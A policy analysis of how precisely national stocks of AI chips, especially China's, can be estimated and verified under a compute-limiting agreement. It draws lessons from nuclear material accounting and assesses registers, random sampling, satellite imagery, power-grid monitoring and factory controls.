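The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated China's capacity at 725 exaflops in 2024 and forecast 1,037 for 2025, according to the reporter 谷. The forecast is 35 per cent below the official figure, but they made it early in the year.

The growth since December fits the supply estimates better. Official capacity rose by about 1.01 million H100e in the nine months to September 2026. Over the same period, Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei implies about 660,000 H100e, and smuggling at the rate ChinaTalk estimates for 2025 would add about 234,000. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China since December. These add up to about 934,000 H100e, excluding chips from other Chinese designers. The official and supply figures could differ because of installation delays, or because owners of smuggled chips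 might not report them to the government.

But the totals have moved further apart. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an IFP estimate from October that China has access to 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million through foreign clouds. That leaves about 3.6 million in China, roughly a million more than the official September figure. Chips awaiting installation, including the H200s in Hong Kong if IFP counted them, may explain some of the gap.

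### What the agreement is worth

The match between ChinaTalk's two estimates adds little precision. If Corvino's range of 1.9 to 5.6 million is a 90% interval, its standard error is about 1.1 million H100e, twice that of the supply estimate. Even if the two estimates were independent and unbiased, combining them would give a standard error only a tenth smaller than the supply estimate's. ChinaTalk says it would be shocked if its total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude, and Corvino accepts that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

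The official figure is better evidence because it refers to equipment in China and its publishers have access to domestic records. A difference of 8 per cent doesn't mean either number is accurate to within 8 per cent. If the official figure also had a standard error of 20 per cent, two unbiased estimates would differ by 8 per cent or less about one time in five. The agreement does make it less likely that the balance is wrong by a factor of three or four.

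The official figure's more basic weakness for verifying an agreement is that it comes from the state whose declaration inspectors would be checking, so they couldn't use it as independent evidence that the declaration was complete. China now has reason to advertise a large total, but it would have reason to report a small one if an agreement limited its chips. In either case, the official figure could omit a secret military data centre.

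Electricity provides only a loose check on the chip count. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, and its own survey of more than 1,000 sites gives over 24 gigawatts. At 0.7 to 1.6 kilowatts per H100e, the estimated 1.75 million H100e would use 1.2 to 2.8 gigawatts, or 5 to 12 per cent of that capacity. Ordinary computing uses data centres too, so a million extra AI chips would not stand out in the national total.

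### Could intelligence agencies get within 5 per cent?

Some people who favour limits on AI chips expect intelligence agencies, which have sources that public researchers lack, to estimate a rival's stock to within 5 per cent fairly easily. They argue that states probably won't try hard to hide their chips until late in the development of AI, so most chips will have ordinary business records. Governments that want an agreement could also help prove how many chips they have.

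Sceptics reply that public estimates vary too widely to justify such confidence. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differed by about 50 per cent on Huawei's production in 2025. The sceptics also doubt that intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might reasonably distrust production records from American chipmakers, and the United States might distrust Chinese ones. Checking these records would be harder if the negotiators were in a hurry.

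The Huawei dispute only partly supports the sceptics. IDC's later count was within 1 per cent of SemiAnalysis's forecast, so a wide spread of estimates can include one that is nearly right, but it is hard to know at the time which one to trust. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, but IDC counted 812,000.

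For China's estimated 1.75 million H100e, a 90% interval of plus or minus 5 per cent requires a standard error of about 53,000, a seventh of the standard error from public data. With public data, the error in lawful imports alone would reach that limit. American officials could nearly eliminate that error with Nvidia's sales records. Even if they also knew the losses exactly, they would still need to estimate smuggling to within about 14 per cent and Chinese production to within about 7 per cent. That seems possible for an agency with access to the internal records of Huawei and the main smugglers, but no published evidence is nearly that precise.

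A Chinese agency estimating the American stock could draw on more published company data, but the stock is far larger. The five biggest American owners had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting their chips abroad. A 5 per cent error on that total is 700,000 H100e, equal to 40 per cent of China's estimated stock.

Whether a 5 per cent error is acceptable depends on how many chips an agreement lets a state keep. Suppose a state with 3 million H100e agrees to destroy all but 10 per cent of its chips, but has another 150,000 H100e (5 per cent) that the other side failed to count. It ends up with about 450,000 H100e instead of 300,000, or 50 per cent more than agreed. If the agreement lets it keep only 1 per cent, the same uncounted chips leave it with 180,000 H100e instead of 30,000, six times the limit.

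## What nuclear material accounting achieved

The closest precedent for counting a country's AI chips is the accounting of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the two main materials of nuclear weapons. Several states made them in secret for decades, and inspectors and researchers have since tried to estimate how much they made. Some of these estimates have been checked against later evidence.

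The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, measures these materials in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Limited budgets are one reason the threshold isn't lower. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. Inspectors apply the threshold to one facility over one accounting period, so it is a strict standard for a country's whole history. But expressing an error in significant quantities still shows roughly how many weapons it could conceal.

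### Measuring a reactor's past output

Officials can falsify paper records, so Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, looked for evidence in the plants themselves. A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, at about one gram per megawatt-day of operation. Other neutrons hit the rest of the core, which in the most common type of plutonium reactor is mainly graphite. Operators replace the fuel many times, but the graphite usually stays for the reactor's whole life. Neutrons gradually convert impurities in it into other isotopes, which are heavier or lighter versions of an element. While the converted share is small,

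**Share converted ≈ σ × Φ**

The fluence, Φ, is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and the cross-section, σ, measures how readily the isotope absorbs them. σ is 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres for the conversion of calcium-40 to calcium-41. A graphite reactor that ran at half capacity for 40 years would have a fluence of roughly 10²², so about 0.4 per cent of its calcium-40 would have become calcium-41. If samples contain twice that share, the reactor had twice the fluence and, with the same fuel and design, made about twice as much plutonium.

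Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10 per cent. Laboratories can measure the isotopes more precisely than that, but inspectors also need a computer model of the reactor and some of its operating history. The method also can't show what the neutrons were used for. Heavy-water reactors in the United States made both plutonium and tritium, another weapons material, and many combinations of the two are consistent with the same fluence.

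Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, developed the idea into the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) explains that inspectors may not know how much of an impurity the graphite originally held. The laboratory therefore compares two isotopes of the same element whose natural ratio is known, such as titanium-48 and titanium-49. A machine inserted into a fuel channel cuts out samples about 1 centimetre wide and 2 centimetres long. Analysts convert each sample's ratio into the amount of plutonium made nearby, then fit a three-dimensional map to the results to estimate production in the whole core. The evidence is hard to fake because only neutrons can change the ratios.

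The main test took place at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that the laboratory took 90 samples from one reactor and estimated its lifetime plutonium production at 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent. The operator had withheld its own figure, which turned out to be within 0.3 per cent of the estimate. That was partly luck, since an estimate with this standard error would come so close only about one time in twenty. The operator had also supplied the reactor's design and operating history, which a hostile state might falsify. With 30 samples and very little such information, the laboratory expected a standard error of 7 per cent.

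### Why enrichment plants are harder

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to around 3 per cent for power-station fuel or more than 90 per cent for weapons. The same plant can often make either. Enrichment also leaves behind depleted uranium, called tails. A tonne of tails could come from making either 220 kilograms of fuel or 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

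Fetter proposes using uranium-234, a rare isotope, as a clue. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10 to 12 per cent higher if the plant was making weapons-grade uranium than if it was making fuel. But the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors need to know what ore the plant used. If the plant made both at once, the ratio falls in between. A state could also hide the incriminating tails, though this would be very hard for a large programme. Fetter calculates that concealing a tenth of American production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of tails.

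More recently, researchers have looked for traces of past enrichment in the equipment. Uranium emits alpha particles, which damage PTFE (Teflon). *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) found that heat measurements on irradiated PTFE could reveal the dose expected from enriching enough uranium for one weapon, and could distinguish weapons-grade production from fuel production. This method only works if the equipment survives. The Soviet Union replaced its original enrichment technology with centrifuges between 1964 and the early 1990s (Podvig, 2011, *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*), so much of the older evidence may be gone.

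Other researchers study the waste left after plants separate plutonium from used fuel. Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, imagines a state that declares one production campaign but secretly ran another to make weapons-grade plutonium. The analysis used the calculated isotopes in the mixed waste to correctly recover each campaign's date and how long its fuel had been irradiated. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) continues this work. Göttsche expects the methods to need at least another decade of development, and notes that no state's published declaration or report mentions using nuclear archaeology.

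### What the national records showed

The United States has published the fullest accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012), the government had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium by 1994 and recorded removing 9.2 tonnes. After a small adjustment for rounding and classified transfers, it should have had 102.3 tonnes, but its physical inventory was 99.5 tonnes. The inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes, the equivalent of unaccounted-for chips, was 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium produced or acquired, or 350 significant quantities.

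The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals* attributes the difference to material stuck in pipes and tanks, poor measurements of waste, spills and clerical errors. About 68 per cent of the difference dates from before the late 1960s, when measurement was less accurate. Crews later recovered 0.4 tonnes while emptying and closing old facilities, which supports this explanation and reduced the difference to 2.4 tonnes. The department attributes another 0.8 tonnes to waste that the Rocky Flats plant shipped to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s.

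The department's estimate of plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes between 1994 and 2009. Most of the increase was newly discarded material, but about 1.4 tonnes came from correcting or completing earlier estimates. The government had access to its own factories and no reason to deceive itself, yet it had misjudged its losses by more than a hundred significant quantities. Göttsche reports similar trouble in Britain, where officials had destroyed many early records and some surviving figures had no units.

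South Africa is the best example of a state helping inspectors to reconstruct its nuclear past. When it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it gave the IAEA thousands of pages of operating records. Inspectors could use the records to calculate how much enriched uranium it should have had, but South Africa had not measured its tails accurately. It calculated the resulting uncertainty as plus or minus 526 kilograms of uranium-235 at 95 per cent confidence, which implies a standard error of 263 kilograms. Under the detection rule used for chips, inspectors could have relied on finding a hidden stock only if it exceeded about 865 kilograms, or 35 significant quantities.

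According to South Africa, the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of 526 kilograms. In 1993 the IAEA judged the declaration consistent with the records but could not rule out extra production. Even with the government's cooperation, the records alone were not enough, and inspectors spent several years remeasuring the waste before they stated that all the highly enriched uranium was accounted for.

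In North Korea, a small amount of physical evidence exposed a false declaration. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single campaign in 1990. Göttsche reports that the plutonium the government showed inspectors contained 2.4 per cent plutonium-240, while the waste pointed to about 2.25 per cent. If both had come from a single campaign, these percentages should have matched. The IAEA's analyses indicated several campaigns, according to a United Nations document.

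Inspectors had much more trouble estimating how much plutonium was missing. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), the IAEA could not tell whether the discrepancy was grams or kilograms, although intelligence and inspections suggested that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms. Göttsche, however, says the agency concluded that kilograms were missing. The IAEA says it asked in late 1992 to return to a suspicious site and take samples below ground, but it never fully reconstructed the production history.

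Estimates for Russia are much less certain because it has never declared its military production. Independent analysts had to assume how much power the reactors had produced (Diakov, *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, 2011). Diakov's own estimates show how much those assumptions matter. Wood and colleagues report that he gave 125 tonnes at one conference in 1995 and 150 tonnes at another a few weeks later, then returned to 125. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2009) put the stock at 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and 950 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, accurate to no better than 30 per cent. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management Use and Disposition* (2024) gives a more recent plutonium figure of 128 tonnes.

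| Case | Error or discrepancy | Relative size | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, plutonium, 1994 | 2.8 tonnes | 2.5% of total acquired | 350 |
| South Africa, enriched uranium, 1993 | ±526 kg of uranium-235 | not stated | 21 |
| North Korea, plutonium, 1992 | possibly 6–13 kg | at least 60 times the declared amount | 1–2 |
| Russia, plutonium, 2008 | at least ±44 tonnes | 30% of estimated stock | 5,400 |
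| Trawsfynydd reactor, plutonium | 189 kg (standard error) | 5.2% of output | 24 |

Sampling Russia's reactors could greatly narrow the range of estimates for its plutonium stock. Wood and colleagues calculate that 13 independent estimates, each with a standard error of 5 per cent, would give a total accurate to about 1.4 per cent. Uncertain losses during plutonium separation would raise the error to roughly 2 per cent, or 2 to 3 tonnes, about the size of the American inventory difference. Errors common to all 13 estimates, such as a fault in the computer model, would not cancel.

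A similar percentage error could matter less for chips, depending on the rule being enforced. America's plutonium stock in 1994 contained about 12,400 significant quantities, so even a small percentage of it was enough for hundreds of bombs. An error of 2.5 per cent in a national stock of 3 million H100e would be 75,000 H100e. That is slightly too few to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in a year, but far more than enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

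### How arms control coped with uncertain stocks

Arms control has often worked without an exact history of production. Baker found that the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear non-proliferation, American-Russian arms limits and test bans had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. The American-Russian treaties limited ready-to-use weapons such as missiles, which satellites and inspectors could count, so the two sides did not have to agree on how much plutonium each had ever made.

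That record can't include undiscovered violations, and it depends on more than accounting. An earlier IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections, though every programme the system missed, including Iraq's, ended or came to light before producing one. Under the stronger system, intelligence agencies pass on tips about suspicious sites, and inspectors can investigate them more easily. For chips, the closest equivalent of the earlier failure would be a register that matches every declared data centre perfectly but omits a secret one.

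### Where chips are easier to count, and where they are harder

Several problems in the American plutonium accounts hardly arise with chips. Plutonium sticks to pipes and dissolves in waste, and every measurement has an error. Chips are separate, numbered objects, so inspectors can get an exact count of the ones they find. Most chips also appear in the records of several companies, so a false sales record might contradict the buyer's invoice or the supplier's shipping log, whereas a secret weapons programme may have only one set of records.

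Old counting errors also matter less for chips than for plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state still has to account for what it made in the 1950s. A fast-growing chip stock consists mostly of recent purchases. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, even a 50 per cent error in the count of chips more than three years old changes the total by just 3 per cent.

The same growth gives inspectors little time. South Africa had stopped making weapons material before inspectors began their work, so the total did not change while they measured the waste. A chip stock growing 2.5 times a year would be six times as large after a two-year audit. The number of chips added during the audit could be much larger than the error that was tolerable at the start, and inspectors would need to verify those chips as well.

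Chips are also harder to account for than plutonium because so many ordinary businesses have legitimate reasons to buy, move and store them. Outside the weapons stockpile and the plant that services it, the US government kept nearly all its plutonium at five sites in 2009. By comparison, a survey of Chinese data centres covered more than 1,000. Detectors can also pick up the radiation plutonium emits, while an unplugged chip emits nothing comparable. The size of chips is a weaker reason, because 8 kilograms of plutonium takes up less space than a single eight-chip server.

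### Could a chip factory hold a similar trace?

Making plutonium in a graphite reactor always changes the graphite. No permanent part of a chip factory is known to accumulate a similarly reliable record of every AI chip made. Tool logs, chemical purchases and worn equipment are possible substitutes, but each has weaknesses that the nuclear methods help to identify.

Tool logs are the most direct evidence of production. A lithography machine's software can record the wafers it exposes, and a copy held by the toolmaker would be harder for the factory to alter. But Fetter warned that operators can change computer records without leaving a trace. A log also has no physical link to the product, unlike the isotopes in graphite. Converting exposures into wafers requires knowing how many exposures each wafer needs in the factory's process.

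Records of a chip factory's chemical purchases would be harder to falsify if inspectors could compare them with suppliers' accounts. A factory uses resists, gases and cleaning chemicals on every wafer, so inspectors could use the quantities to estimate its maximum output. But most advanced wafers are used for phone and computer chips, which need the same chemicals, so purchases of materials for advanced packaging would be a better guide to AI chip output.

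Worn machine parts are limited evidence of how many AI chips a factory has made. Technicians replace them, so a part shows at most how much work the machine has done since the last replacement. Parts may also wear similarly whatever chip the factory makes, much as tritium in a heavy-water reactor indicates the reactor's total activity but not what it produced. Fetter also considered physical damage to reactor materials and judged it a less accurate measure than isotopes.

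Discarded dies, like uranium tails, might show which products a factory had been making, because they still carry the circuit design. If half the AI dies on a wafer fail, the factory discards as many as it sends on. But a state could crush the discarded dies far more easily than it could hide 100,000 tonnes of uranium.

The nuclear research suggests how to test these ideas. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's programme ran from 1992 to 1998, with several years of laboratory work before the results from Trawsfynydd. For chips, a cooperative factory could give researchers its tool logs, chemical invoices, used parts and scrap, but withhold its production figures until they had made an estimate. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with some logs falsified, because Trawsfynydd tested the method's accuracy with an honest operator, and the hard cases involve a dishonest one.

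## Checking a declared stock under an agreement

Inspectors of AI chips would begin much as the IAEA did in South Africa, with a government's declaration and its old records. Under an agreement, factories could register every new chip, and its movements could then be monitored. For chips made before registration began, inspectors would have only the state's declaration and whatever evidence they could check it against.

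### The baseline declaration

Scher and colleagues give each state 120 days to register its clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents, but their timetable starts with the largest sites, and they expect the search for the smallest clusters to take two years.

| Cluster size | Under monitoring by | Time the cluster needs for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
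| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each size of cluster comes under monitoring at about the time it could finish a banned run, except for the very largest sites, which could pass the limit within hours. Monitoring would cover most chips early, because a fairly small number of large data centres hold most of them.

A staged timetable also gives a state more opportunity to hide chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They propose sending inspectors to the big data centres on the first day to stop chips from leaving. But a state could also move chips out during the negotiations, so what inspectors find on the first day is weak evidence of what the state owned a year earlier.

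Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from sellers, including chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. They argue that even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records rather than all of them.

Where the records include serial numbers, inspectors could match them against the register chip by chip.

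| Seller's records | Chip is on the state's register | Chip is not on the register |
|---|---|---|
| Chip went to this country | The two sources agree | The state has to explain where the chip went |
| Chip went to another country | Somebody smuggled or resold it | The chip appears only as a gap in the other country's register |

If every state with AI chips joined the agreement and Nvidia handed over all its serial numbers, each number should appear on exactly one state's register. Inspectors would then have an exact list of the Nvidia chips missing from the registers, including smuggled chips that today's estimates leave out of every country's total. The list wouldn't show which country the missing chips were in.

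The list also wouldn't show which chips still worked. At a failure rate of 3 per cent a year, about 2.5 per cent of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had already failed, or the equivalent of 500,000 H100s out of 20 million. Their owners had no reason to get a certificate of destruction, so a chip scrapped in 2024 would look the same on the list as one in a secret data centre. The list would also include chips in clusters too small to require registration. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would shorten the list, but only by removing chips that still exist.

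The comparison is also only as reliable as the seller's records. The Chinese government could hardly alter Nvidia's, but American inspectors would have less reason to trust Huawei's, and Chinese-designed chips provide about half of the computing power in China. Samsung's records could help by showing how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory it sold directly to Chinese buyers, which outsiders estimate at 11.4 million. With the true number, inspectors could ask Huawei and its suppliers to account for every stack as part of a chip, unused stock or scrap.

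### Are the declared chips there?

A state that has moved chips elsewhere might still list them at a declared site and hope that nobody checks. If the other side knows about the chips from Nvidia's records, leaving them off the register would raise questions at once.

Baker describes a check in which inspectors choose identifiers at random from the register, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they confirm that each one is present. An operator could claim to have just shipped a missing chip elsewhere, so Baker suggests that chips stay at a site for a minimum period after they arrive.

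Suppose that a share f of the entries is false and that inspectors check n entries. The chance that every check finds a genuine chip is (1 − f)ⁿ, so

**Chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

To reach a chance P, inspectors need

**n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)**

If 1 per cent of entries are false, about 300 random checks (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99) give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. This number hardly depends on the size of the register, as long as the sample is a small part of it. The table applies the formula to a register of 3 million H100s.

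| False entries | Share of register | What the missing chips could do in a year | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 2.7% | One run of 10²⁷ operations | 111 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 375 runs of 10²⁴ operations | 299 |
| 800 | 0.027% | One run of 10²⁵ operations | 11,200 |
| 80 | 0.0027% | One run of 10²⁴ operations | 110,000 |

At 100 chips a day, an inspector would need three days to check 299 chips, not counting travel, and more than four working years to check 110,000. Sampling can therefore quickly detect that a state has moved tens of thousands of declared chips, but would take far longer to detect the removal of a single rack.

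Random checks require a lot of travel. If the 3 million chips were spread evenly over 1,000 sites, 300 random checks would take inspectors to about 260 of them. Checking 30 chips at each of ten sites would mean less travel, but if the state had emptied ten whole sites, which is also 1 per cent of the total, the inspectors would have only about a 10 per cent chance of visiting one of them. The formula works only if inspectors draw chips at random from the whole register and check each one, wherever it is.

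Some false entries will be honest mistakes. If clerks got one entry in a thousand wrong, inspectors who checked 300 entries would find at least one mistake about a quarter of the time. A single mismatch should therefore lead to more checks at that site before anyone makes an accusation.

Scher and Thiergart describe a system that could eventually show roughly where a chip is by having it exchange signed messages with servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a different machine. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that versions secure enough to resist a capable state were at least two years away. Inspectors could check chips in person without new technology, but they would need permission to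 enter the buildings.

### Was anything left out?

A register can omit a whole building even if every entry on it is true. Inspectors can start looking for omissions at the declared sites, where extra chips would be easiest to explain away. Baker proposes that they count the chips in each server room, read the identifiers on some of them, and compare the building with its plans to make sure no room has been left out.

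To judge how many chips could be hidden in the rest of the country, inspectors can compare the number they have confirmed with an independent estimate of the total stock. The most a state could plausibly be hiding is the top of the estimate's range minus the confirmed number. The 90% interval for chips inside China at the end of 2025 was roughly 1.3 to 2.7 million H100e. If China had declared 1.75 million and inspectors had confirmed them all, up to 950,000 more could have existed without taking the total outside the interval. A confirmed declaration of 2.5 million would have left room for only 200,000. A truthful declaration of 1.4 million would therefore look more suspicious than one of 2.5 million, which puts an honest state with few chips at a disadvantage.

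Tracing chips to their owners can narrow the range. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. They call the units chips, but Epoch AI's total is in H100 equivalents (H100e), and a million H100e could be 400,000 Blackwells or 6.7 million H20s.

Of the 4.5 million H100e without a named owner, the dataset assigns 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about 1 million H100e to stay untraced, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The number is based on their judgement of how well the tracing would go. The bound also holds only if chips with known owners aren't hidden, but a government could order a company to hide its chips. Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the total, or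 about 3 million H100e, to particular large data centres.

Satellites can find large sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. In a test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts, a size they equate with about 10,000 H100e, but missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection begins to fail, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

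The main clue is cooling, because a site with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers of a kind usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with only 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

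The number of candidate sites also grows quickly as sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough that inspectors could visit them all. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100e.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide a site, inspectors can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. How soon such a site could break a limit on training compute depends on where the limit is set. At the 16-bit training speed used for the earlier comparison of limits, 100,000 H100s would need about ten months for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, and 10,000 would need eight years. Either site could exceed 10²⁴ operations within three days.

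### Searching for small sites through the power grid

A developer might also divide a training run among many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how many inspections it would take to catch one. Each site in the main example has 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty allows without registration. With cooling, each site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households.

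A site with its own electricity meter would stand out because it uses power steadily day and night. In one set of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load. A site that shares a meter with a much larger business is harder to notice. Parshall assumes that the business would have to use at least five times as much electricity as the chips to hide them, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough.

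At 40 per cent of its 8-bit peak, an H100 does about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 5.1 × 10²² in two years. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 2,000 chips, or 124 sites with 16 chips each. Parshall raises the number of sites to 131 because splitting a run among sites wastes some computation. The calculation limits a run to two years because a run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one.

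If inspectors visit a random share x of the possible hosts, the chance that they miss all 131 sites is (1 − x)¹³¹. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

**x = 1 − 0.05^(1/131) ≈ 2.26 per cent**

**235,000 × 0.0226 ≈ 5,300 visits in two years, or about 2,650 a year**

Parshall's own figure is 2,649. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The 131 sites would hold about 2,100 chips, or 0.07 per cent of a stock of 3 million, too few for any national count to reveal that they were missing.

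Smaller runs are much harder to detect because they use fewer sites, which gives inspectors fewer chances to find one. The last row below applies the same formula to the draft treaty's limit.

| Operations in the run | Sites of 16 H100s | Visits a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | about 91,000 |

The figures also assume that a visit always finds chips that are present. If visits find them only half the time, the number needed for the 10²⁶ run doubles. Parshall assumes that electricity data will expose every site whose host is too small. In a test that added simulated sites of various sizes to real meter data, the simplest screening method missed 17 to 26 per cent of them, and missed more of the smaller ones. For 16-chip sites, allowing for such misses multiplies the number of visits by 1.9. Together, the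 two corrections bring the number of visits to about 10,000 a year, still a third of OSHA's total.

A bigger limitation is that the method needs trustworthy electricity data. Parshall applies it to a domestic case, in which inspectors trust the meters and the government wants to find the chips. A government hiding its own chips could control both the grid company and the data. Foreign inspectors would therefore need independent measurements. Parshall would take these on local power lines, and the United States alone has about 200,000 of them. Grid monitoring is thus much better suited to catching private groups than to checking a rival state.

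### Closing the inflow

Searches become more useful if no new chips can reach hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors only need to search for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. The stock equation shows why:

**Hidden stock now = hidden stock at entry + chips that have escaped since − hidden chips that have failed or come to light**

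If no new chips reach secret sites, the hidden stock can only shrink, and evidence accumulates from one search to the next. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a particular secret site. If each year's search is independent, they have a 67 per cent chance of finding it within five years. But if new chips keep reaching secret sites, the state can replace the sites it loses, and a search that finds nothing one year is little evidence that there is nothing to find the next.

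Preventing undeclared chips from entering the stock begins with a list of the factories that make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that make the leading AI chips. Baker proposes installing instruments on the production machines, checking each factory's purchases of materials against its reported output, and watching the gates for undeclared shipments. Inspectors have done similar work under a 1987 treaty, which allowed them to monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years.

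Inspectors can then check different companies' logs against each other. Suppose memory makers report sending 8 million stacks to a packaging plant that makes Nvidia's B300, which uses eight stacks per chip. The plant should have started 1 million packages. If 98 per cent work, there should be 980,000 good chips and 20,000 failed ones. If only 970,000 good chips leave through the monitored gate, 10,000 are missing, or about 25,000 H100e. The plant could explain the gap by saying that its yield had fallen to 97 per cent, so inspectors have to count the failed packages and see them destroyed.

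Each working chip would receive a registered identity, ideally a secret key as well as a serial number, before it left the plant. Inspectors would follow the shipment and confirm that the same chip had arrived at a declared site. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any factory where such tracking isn't possible must stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap total output. If monitoring and smuggling controls proved unworkable, the fallback would be to ban all new AI chips. Inspectors could check a ban more easily, but it would also rule out uses of the chips that would otherwise be permitted.

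The controls would have to be very tight. At 2026 growth rates, companies will sell about 33 million H100e this year. If 1 per cent escaped the controls, the hidden stock would grow by 330,000 H100e, enough for four year-long runs of 10²⁷ operations each. A cap on output would make a 1 per cent leak less dangerous.

Koopmanschap and Barten believe that tracking of this kind would be technically sufficient today, mainly because so few companies make the essential parts. They do not assess the legal and commercial obstacles, and their list of essential companies leaves out the Chinese ones. In China, inspectors would need access to SMIC, to the memory maker CXMT and to the factories that Huawei reportedly runs itself. An undeclared production line at any of them would again add untracked chips to the country's stock.

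Delaying factory monitoring would also leave more chips with no monitored history. If the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a six-month delay would increase the number of these chips by 58 per cent. States could avoid some of this increase by recording new chips before they agree on any limits, and Scher and colleagues include early tracking among the steps that governments could take now.

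### Do older chips defeat the count?

Pessimists think too many chips have already been sold for any later system to work. Scher and Thiergart concede that finding the millions of chips that already exist could be quite difficult. The pessimists are right for a limit as strict as 10²⁴ operations, because no public estimate of a national stock is nearly precise enough.

Older chips are often said to matter less every year, partly because they become a smaller share of the total. A million hidden H100e would be about 2.4 per cent of the roughly 42 million sold by September 2026. If sales kept growing at the same rate, the hidden chips would be less than 1 per cent of the total a year later. This makes them less important under a rule about ratios between countries, but a million H100e can do the same training run however many chips others own. Their share also shrinks this quickly only if rapid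 production continues, which an agreement might well prevent.

Without replacements, 5 to 36 per cent of working chips would fail in five years, depending on the failure rate. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let the surviving chips do more. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. Parshall assumes a slower gain of 50 per cent a year if an agreement restricts AI research.

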